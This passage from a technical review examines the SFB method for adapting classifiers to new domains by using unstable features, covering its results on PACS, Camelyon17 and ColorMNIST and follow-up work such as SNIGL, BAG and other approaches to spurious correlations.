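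SFB's objective also favours the combination. The joint predictor adds the log-odds from each part, so a raw $X_U$ that is independent of the label can't reduce the joint loss, but the combination can. The complementarity penalty wouldn't have ruled out the raw pair, because its covariances in the two classes cancel exactly.

So SFB's success on CE-DD doesn't necessarily show that it tolerates violations of complementarity, because it may have learned features that satisfy the condition. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* doesn't report which features the network learned. Measuring the dependence between them within each class would help to settle whether they satisfy it.

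### PACS and Camelyon17

PACS contains 9,991 images of seven kinds of object, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles. The model is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, and each style is the test domain once. The network is ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracies are again percentages.

| Test style | ERM | IRM | ACTIR | SFB before adaptation | SFB after adaptation |
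|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.0 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Art paintings | 79.3 | 78.7 | 82.5 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Cartoons | 74.3 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 73.7 | 76.6 |
| Sketches | 65.4 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 69.7 | 71.8 |

Adaptation adds 2.1 to 2.9 points in every style. With five runs and standard errors of up to about two points, some of these gains would be unconvincing on their own, but improvement in all four styles makes them more convincing. ACTIR is still ahead on art paintings and level on cartoons. SFB's biggest lead is on sketches, and most of it was there before adaptation, so that part can't come from relearning unstable features. Jiang and Veitch suspect that ACTIR struggles with sketches because they lack colour, unlike the other three styles.

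Nearly all the ERM, IRM and ACTIR figures match those Jiang and Veitch had already published, so "Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier" probably reuses them. SFB was tried with several learning rates, while the earlier experiments used only one. This makes comparisons between methods less reliable than SFB's before-and-after comparison.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* presents PACS as a real dataset on which there is no reason to believe complementarity holds, but PACS has no known causal structure to check this against. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a method that chooses among three candidate structures. On PACS, it chose one structure when the test style was photographs or cartoons, and another when it was art paintings. On synthetic data, choices made with similar margins were right between 65% and 86% of the time. This is weak evidence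 that one causal structure may not fit the whole dataset.

PACS is also a weak test of changes in class balance, which can break stability. The SFB experiments follow Jiang and Veitch's setup, which resamples the images so that all seven classes are equally common in every style.

Camelyon17 is closer to the medical uses that motivate the method. It contains tissue images from five hospitals that stain and scan their samples differently, and the task is to detect tumours. Three hospitals supply data for training, a fourth for choosing settings and the fifth for testing. ERM and IRM both scored 90.2%, and SFB went from 89.8% to 90.3% with adaptation, a difference well within the error.

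"Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier" explains the result by arguing that SFB should help only where enforcing stability helps, meaning where IRM beats ERM in the test domain. IRM doesn't beat ERM on Camelyon17, at least for a well-tuned network with ImageNet training. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the paper's only medical experiment offers no evidence of a useful gain.

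Tuning mattered far more, adding about 20 points to the roughly 70% that Jiang and Veitch had reported for ERM and IRM on the same data. The gain came from cutting the learning rate to a tenth and training for one pass instead of 25. ACTIR's published 77.7% used the older settings, and "Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier" warns that it is probably too low.

### The argument for robustness

The paper uses an inequality to argue informally that the bias correction should usually help even without complementarity. Without complementarity, the pseudo-labels' accuracy on each class can vary with the unstable feature, so $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ become functions $\epsilon_0(X_U)$ and $\epsilon_1(X_U)$, but Algorithm 1 still uses their averages.

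Let $f_*(X_U)$ be the true probability of label 1 given the unstable feature, and let $Z = \epsilon_0(X_U) - \epsilon_1(X_U)$ be the gap between the two accuracies. The corrected classifier can pick a different label from the best possible one only where

$$\left|f_*(X_U) - 0.5\right| \le \frac{\left|Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]\right|}{2\big(\epsilon_0(X_U) + \epsilon_1(X_U) - 1\big)}$$

The condition is the same for a classifier that uses the pseudo-labels without correction, except that $|Z|$ replaces $|Z - \mathbb{E}[Z]|$. Most random quantities are usually closer to their average than to zero, so the correction should usually allow fewer mistakes.

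The argument works best when the pseudo-labels are much more accurate on one class than on the other, because the correction removes the average gap. In CE-DD the average gap is zero by symmetry, so the two conditions are identical and the argument can't explain SFB's result there. The argument also covers only two classes, while PACS has seven.

### Finding a stable predictor

The authors call the need for a stable and calibrated predictor perhaps the greatest challenge in applying SFB. Sometimes causal knowledge identifies the stable features in advance, as in the diabetes example. With images, a network has to find them, and its success depends on how the training domains differ. For example, if the link between colour and label were the same in every training domain, IRM's penalty would not discourage the network from using colour.

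Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Should Bias be Eliminated?*, object that SFB assumes too much here. A network may learn the stable features poorly because the training domains are too similar or there are too few labels, or the features may contain little information. The pseudo-labels may then be close to random. Theorem 4.6 allows for a weak predictor, given enough unlabelled data, but not for one whose supposedly stable features contain some information about colour.

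The ColorMNIST results show how much the choice of stability penalty can matter. With three penalties, including IRM's, SFB scored between 69.0% and 72.5% before adaptation and between 88.2% and 88.7% after it. With a fourth, CLOvE, which penalises poor calibration in the training domains, SFB scored 67.0% before adaptation, only two points below the lowest of the others, but just 77.0% after it, with a standard error of 6.6 points over ten runs.

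## How other researchers received and used the idea

Eastwood and his co-authors presented *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* as a poster at an ICML 2023 workshop on spurious correlations, invariance and stability. NeurIPS accepted it for its main conference the same year. The theorem and algorithm stayed essentially the same between the anonymous NeurIPS submission and the published version, but the evidence in the main text changed.

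### From submission to publication

The submission put Camelyon17, the tumour dataset on which SFB gained almost nothing, in its main results table and CE-DD, the synthetic dataset that violates complementarity, in an appendix. The published version swaps them and gives Camelyon17 one sentence in the main text. The submission also cited Camelyon17 and PACS as a sign that SFB may tolerate violations of complementarity, whereas the published version cites CE-DD and PACS. On CE-DD, the network may have learned features that satisfy complementarity, so this may not be the stronger evidence it appears to be.

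More usefully, the published results add a comparison with plain pseudo-labelling using ERM and IRM networks. This comparison matters most on PACS, where a sceptic could suspect that any method would improve if given access to the test images. The table gives the change in accuracy from adapting, in percentage points.

| Test style | ERM | IRM | SFB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | +0.7 | +0.8 | +2.1 |
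| Art paintings | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.3 |
| Cartoons | −0.2 | −0.3 | +2.9 |
| Sketches | −2.3 | −2.7 | +2.1 |

Only SFB improves in all four styles. The comparison is imperfect because the standard errors for plain pseudo-labelling reach almost five points and SFB starts from a differently trained network. Still, the result makes it less likely that SFB's gains come only from extra exposure to the test data.

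The algorithm changed slightly between submission and publication. The submission drew a random pseudo-label for each example, while the published version trains on the predicted probabilities. The submission also trained its joint predictor by adding log-odds and subtracted the base rate only when adapting. The published version subtracts the base rate during both training and adaptation.

The published version distinguishes SFB from co-training partly on the grounds that SFB trains the unstable classifier in a single iteration. But its main ColorMNIST score comes from three rounds of adaptation, which is closer to co-training than the comparison suggests.

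The submission called the complementarity condition the method's most significant theoretical limitation. The published version still calls for weakening it, but puts more emphasis on the difficulty of getting a stable and calibrated predictor. Later critics have mostly focused on the stable predictor.

### Adaptation on graphs

There is little evidence that other researchers have taken up SFB. Many papers on unstable features have a similar aim but don't use its method, though at least two build directly on its bias correction.

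Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution*, apply the idea to graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. One of their synthetic datasets works much like ColorMNIST. The stable feature is a small shape, such as a house or a cycle, which determines the graph's label. It is attached to a larger base, such as a tree or a wheel, which is an unstable feature. In the more biased version of the dataset, each shape is paired with its own particular base 90% of the time.

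Their method, SNIGL, first changes how the network finds stable features. A substructure can be sufficient for a label without being necessary, if some graphs with that label lack it. It can also be necessary but not sufficient, if graphs with other labels have it too. SNIGL looks for substructures that are both, by maximising a lower bound on the probability that a substructure $c$ is a necessary and sufficient cause of a label $y$:

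$$\max\left(\frac{P(Y=y \mid C=c) - P(Y=y)}{1 - P(C=c)},\; 0\right)$$

The numerator measures how much the substructure raises the probability of the label. The denominator is the share of graphs without the substructure, so a common substructure scores higher than a rare one that raises the probability by the same amount.

Some labels have no such substructure, and for these SNIGL falls back on the unstable features. It trains a classifier on those features using pseudo-labels in the test domain, then applies SFB's bias correction. SNIGL assumes complementarity, and Chen and colleagues name this assumption as a key limitation. To encourage complementarity, SNIGL uses a more thorough independence penalty than the computationally light one SFB borrowed from Jiang and Veitch.

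SNIGL's adaptation step differs slightly from SFB's, though, and the differences look like mistakes. SNIGL's rule for combining predictions adds the log-odds of the base rate, where SFB subtracts them. The proof correctly multiplies the prior odds by the evidence from each feature, but then replaces that evidence with the odds of the label given each feature, which already include the prior. In the earlier example of two uninformative features and an 80% base rate, SNIGL's rule gives 98% instead of 80%.

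This probably did little damage to the results on molecules. Chen and colleagues score those by ROC-AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and adding the same constant to every example's log-odds doesn't change the ranking. The constant would matter to anyone who used the predicted probabilities or classified molecules with a 50% threshold.

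SNIGL's stated procedure also rounds the stable predictions into pseudo-labels, but it estimates their accuracy with formulas that assume the labels were drawn at random. On ColorMNIST, the rounded labels would be right 75% of the time, while the formulas give 62.5%, so the correction would be too large. If colour matched its training-time meaning 70% of the time, the corrected classifier would estimate 90%. The joint predictor would then follow colour when it disagreed with shape, and accuracy would fall from 75% to 70%.

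SNIGL scored higher than every method it was compared with. On the dataset of shapes and bases, it scored 80.0% with the weaker bias and 78.2% with the stronger one, against 72.0% and 70.4% for the next best method. The lead with the stronger bias could be due to chance, because SNIGL's scores there had a standard deviation of nine points over four runs. In predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV, its ROC-AUC was 0.728, against 0.707 for the runner-up, when the test molecules had different core structures from the training ones. When they differed in size, it was 0.634 against 0.624.

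These comparisons don't show how much the unstable features contributed, because SNIGL also finds its stable features in a new way. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the unstable features on four molecular datasets. Performance dropped clearly on two and barely changed on the other two, one of which was the HIV data. They suggest that the stable substructures were already adequate in the latter two. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it separately. They also didn't run this test on the synthetic data, where the leads were largest, or include SFB among the methods compared.

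Other researchers who work on graphs still prefer to discard unstable features. LIRS, a method presented at ICLR in 2025, also learns these features, but does so to remove them.

### Relying less on the stable predictor

Li and colleagues call SFB the most relevant earlier work and try to make it work with weak stable features and changes in class balance. In their model, the environment influences both the background of a photograph and how common each animal is. Camels, for example, are more common in deserts than in meadows. The animal's appearance is an effect of the label, so SFB's stability assumption fails when class balance changes.

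Bias-Aware Generalization (BAG) keeps SFB's pseudo-labels and bias correction, but splits the single stable relation that SFB learns between features and label into a content predictor and a label prior. BAG learns the prior instead of treating it as a constant.

BAG also gets a second use out of the unstable features, as clues to which kind of domain an example comes from. It trains one classifier on the unstable features for each training domain and averages their predictions, weighted by how likely each domain is:

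$$q(Y \mid X_U) = \sum_e P(e \mid X_U)\, P(Y \mid X_U, e)$$

A sandy background suggests a desert, so the classifier trained on deserts gets most of the weight. This weighting needs no pseudo-labels, so it can work even when the stable features are useless.

An average of the training domains' predictions always lies between them. On ColorMNIST, the probability that a red digit has label 1 is 80% in one training domain and 90% in the other. Half the digits are red in both, so colour doesn't indicate the domain, and the average is 85%. The true figure in the test domain is 10%. Averaging can help when a new domain resembles one of the training domains, but only the pseudo-labels can reveal that a relation has reversed, and they still depend on an informative stable predictor.

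BAG also assumes complementarity. Its guarantee that a network can separate stable from unstable features requires all the underlying features to be independent of each other given the label and the domain, which is a stronger condition than complementarity. The guarantee also requires at least one more domain than there are dimensions of unstable features, so three training styles, as in PACS, would cover only two dimensions. Li and colleagues report that BAG beats both invariant methods and recent methods that use unstable features, on synthetic data and standard benchmarks.

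### Other ways to keep unstable features

If some labels from the new domain are available, complementarity becomes unnecessary. Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, study this for linear regression when the relation between inputs and outcome drifts over time. They split the vector of regression coefficients at time $t$ into two parts:

$$\gamma_t = \beta^{\text{inv}} + \delta_t$$

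The part $\beta^{\text{inv}}$ is constant over time, so the method can use the whole history to estimate it. The part $\delta_t$ changes, so only recent labelled data help to estimate it. The two parts lie in separate subspaces, which the method also finds from the history.

The split reduces the number of labels needed. In one simulation with ten inputs, the relation is constant along seven of the ten dimensions. A standard regression on 30 recent observations has to estimate ten coefficients, but Lazzaretto and colleagues need to estimate only three, because they have already estimated the rest from 6,000 older observations. They prove that this gives a lower prediction error than using recent data alone. Jiang and Veitch's ACTIR reduces the need for labels in the same way when it adapts from ten labelled images. The main assumption is that the split found in the past still holds in the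 future, which corresponds to the stability assumption in SFB.

In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) also adapt to new domains without labels. Unlike SFB, their method doesn't explicitly divide features into stable and unstable ones, so it doesn't have to find a stable predictor first. Their model makes each prediction using the unlabelled examples that have arrived so far as context, much as a language model picks up a task from its prompt. They report significant improvements in new domains. But the network has to learn how to use its context from the training domains, and in ColorMNIST's training domains the relation between colour and label never reverses. SFB's formula is derived from a proof rather than learned from examples, so it works even when the relation reverses.

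Several other methods from the period also keep unstable features, but they have different requirements. Sun and colleagues' method adapts to changes in how common each combination of class and nuisance factor is, but it needs labels for the nuisance factor during training. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (2023) keeps both a robust model and a shortcut model and uses their confidence to choose between them. *Spurious Feature Diversification* (2023) relies on having many unstable features, so that when some are misleading, the others dilute the error. It doesn't adapt, and it would fail on ColorMNIST, which has only one unstable feature.

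### Whether discarding was worth it

All of this work assumes that unstable features are dangerous enough to need special treatment. Nastl and Hardt tested a closely related assumption in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* (2024). They picked out the features that plausibly cause the outcome in each of 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, from areas such as health, employment and education, and compared models that used only those features with models that used all the features.

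In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were more accurate than those with only the causal features, both in the original domain and in the new one. The drop in accuracy between domains was also no smaller for the models with only causal features. Causal features are not exactly the same as stable ones, since an effect of the label can be stable too, but people who pick stable features by hand usually look for direct causes of the label.

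This supports Eastwood and colleagues' claim that discarding features is wasteful, but not their solution, because the winning models used every feature in a fixed way, without adapting. Suppose the link between colour and label that ColorMNIST models learn in training held 80% of the time in the test domain, slightly below the training average of 85%. ERM would rely on colour and be right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for shape alone. SFB would also rely on colour and would need much more work to reach the same 80%.

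Gupta and colleagues similarly complain that no proposal in the field for discarding spurious correlations convincingly beats ERM. Kostin and colleagues' more recent finding that ERM often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks supports this, as does the tie between ERM and IRM on Camelyon17. SFB's advantage over ERM is largest where an unstable relation changes so much that using it as before becomes harmful, and so far the clearest examples are datasets that researchers built to include such changes.
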